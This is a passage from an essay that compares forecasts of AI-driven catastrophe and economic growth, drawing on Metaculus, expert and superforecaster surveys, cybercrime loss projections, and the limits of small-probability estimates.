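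The forecasts on Metaculus, where anyone can register a prediction, are also about deaths rather than economic output. In a copy of its pages from late 2024, users gave a 30% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they put the chance that AI would be the cause, if a global catastrophe occurred, at 37% in the late-2024 copy and 28% by August 2025. Multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that AI would be the cause gives about 8% to 11%, similar to the median expert's figure for rapid progress.

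Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* concerns an economic boom. In December 2024, its users gave a 59% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. A sharp rebound from a collapse would also count, so a "yes" would not rule out a catastrophe.

### Cybercrime losses

The institute's survey also included one economic loss that anyone can check every year, the amount that victims of internet crime report to the FBI.

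| Median expert's forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts are quite cautious. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The forecast for rapid progress implies growth of only 22% a year, and the one for slow progress 14%. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. But experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more with rapid progress. Many expected deception to cause most of the increase through faked video and voices, automated choice of victims and personalised messages.

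None of this approaches a large fall in world output. If the United States lost $70 billion and other countries lost the same share of their output, the worldwide total would be about $250 billion, or 0.2% of 2025 output. Much of that would be stolen money rather than lost production. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) notes that cybercrime does harm through many separate incidents, while companies' safety policies usually concern single large attacks. An accurate forecast of fraud would therefore be little help in estimating the chance that one attack stops a country's payments. The report also says AI's net effect on cybercrime could be positive.

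### Economists who expect faster growth

Karger and colleagues asked directly about output, though only in the United States, in a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent eight hours on average and forecast average yearly growth for 2025–2030 and 2045–2050, both overall and under different scenarios of AI progress.

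| Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2045–2050 | Overall | With rapid AI progress | Low forecast with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

The low forecast is the 10th percentile, meaning the respondent sees a 10% chance that growth will be lower. So even a typical respondent's low forecast has the economy growing. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution, about 4% of it was below zero growth with rapid AI progress, compared with about 7% overall. Economists therefore seem to think rapid AI progress makes it less likely that the American economy will be smaller in 2050 than in 2045.

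The instructions let respondents enter −100% if they thought the question would become meaningless, for instance because human economic activity had ceased. But people who thought this had a 5% chance of happening couldn't record it, because the lowest figure they gave was their 10th percentile. Karger and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to each person's three forecasts, so the probabilities of extreme falls come from the shape of the curve. For someone who gave the economists' median answers for rapid progress (1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%), the curve implies a little under a 1% chance that output would shrink by 10% over the five years. That is probably too low, because extreme growth rates are more common than a bell curve implies.

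Karger and colleagues also contacted experts and superforecasters whose median forecast was below −2% or above 30% a year, in case they had made a mistake. Growth of −2% a year for five years adds up to a fall of nearly 10%, so the researchers would have contacted anyone who thought a catastrophic fall more likely than not. Forecasters could keep their answers, and the check didn't cover their 10th percentile forecasts.

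Five-year averages hide more than any of this. Suppose output grows by 2.5%, falls by 10% the next year, and then grows by 5% a year for three years. It ends the five years 7% higher, which is average growth of 1.3% a year. That is above the economists' low forecast, despite the catastrophic fall. A disaster in 2035 would fall outside both periods, and rebuilding could even raise the later growth rate if it was still under way in 2045.

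Some respondents did have such disasters in mind. One economist wrote that humanity could lose control of AI or of global stability, "potentially destroying most of human civilization and thus reducing GDP growth to 0". In that case, output would fall enormously, and growth would rise to zero only once output stopped falling.

Economists can therefore expect faster growth and still take catastrophe seriously. If a respondent whose forecast was otherwise centred on 3.5% added a 5% chance of total collapse, their median would drop only to about 3.35%. The study is good evidence that economists don't expect AI to shrink the American economy, but it barely measures how likely they think a disaster is.

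### Superforecasters and AI experts since 2022

In 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, which Rose Hadshar described in a post written with the institute. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages, first alone and later in teams that debated their reasons. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported the results:

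| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion did little to close this gap. Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, which would push the experts' figures up. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, often about politics, and many knew little about AI.

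Both groups underestimated AI's progress in the tournament. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. More recent forecasts may also be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

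These mistakes are a reason to think rapid progress is more likely, but they don't show that either group is wrong about its consequences. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median expert would put the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10%.

By 2026 superforecasters thought an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was slightly more likely than experts did (70% compared with 62%), so the 2022 gap doesn't mean superforecasters expect AI to be harmless. The two groups may disagree most about whether a serious accident could grow into a disaster for all of humanity, which is also what matters most for world output.

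The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

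The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such harm might come.

### How far to trust small probabilities

Estimates from well-known people in AI vary far more than the two groups' medians. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these figures refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton described giving such numbers as "just making a wild guess", though Carlsmith does set out the steps behind his estimate of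 more than 10% by 2070.

Surveys reduce the influence of any one person's guess, but they can't remove errors that most respondents share, and small changes in wording can have enormous effects. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds in the form "1 in X". Wording probably affects professional forecasters less, but most of the expert medians in the 2026 survey are still round numbers such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so the difference between 1% and 2% may reflect little more than which round number came to mind.

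Small probabilities are hard to check even with a long record. It would take about 800 independent questions to show reliably that events a forecaster calls 1% likely actually happen 2% of the time. Short-range questions can build up such a record. In 2022, 35 forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave an 81% chance that the answer to a question about that year's FBI losses would be yes, and it was. That one result hardly distinguishes them from forecasters who would have said 60%. A forecast for 2100 can't be tested in time to be useful, and a few years without a disaster barely help. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance by 2030, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, the odds that the second is right rise by less than 1%.

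Organisers sometimes reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, because the real outcome would be known too late to score them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends this method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can check soon. It encourages forecasters to think hard about the evidence that would persuade other skilled forecasters, but it also rewards them for repeating a shared mistake. The paper acknowledges that any improvement in accuracy might be limited to the next one to five years.

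The institute's use of medians also affects estimates of expected losses. Suppose 60 of 100 experts give a disaster a 1% chance, 30 give it 5% and 10 give it 50%. The median is 1%, but the average is about 7%, so the expected loss is about seven times as large if it is based on the average. Neither is obviously right, because the ten may know something the others don't or may be wrong. Such disagreement is common. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

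The institute could easily add a question about world output to such a survey. It could ask for the probability that real world output will fall by at least 10% from its previous peak within three years, before 2035 and before 2050, and how much lower that probability would be if AI progress stopped today. The second part would cover disasters that AI helps to cause or makes worse, without requiring anyone to decide whether a war or an outbreak was an AI disaster. World Bank data would eventually settle the first part, but answers to the second could not be checked because nobody could observe the world in which AI progress had stopped.
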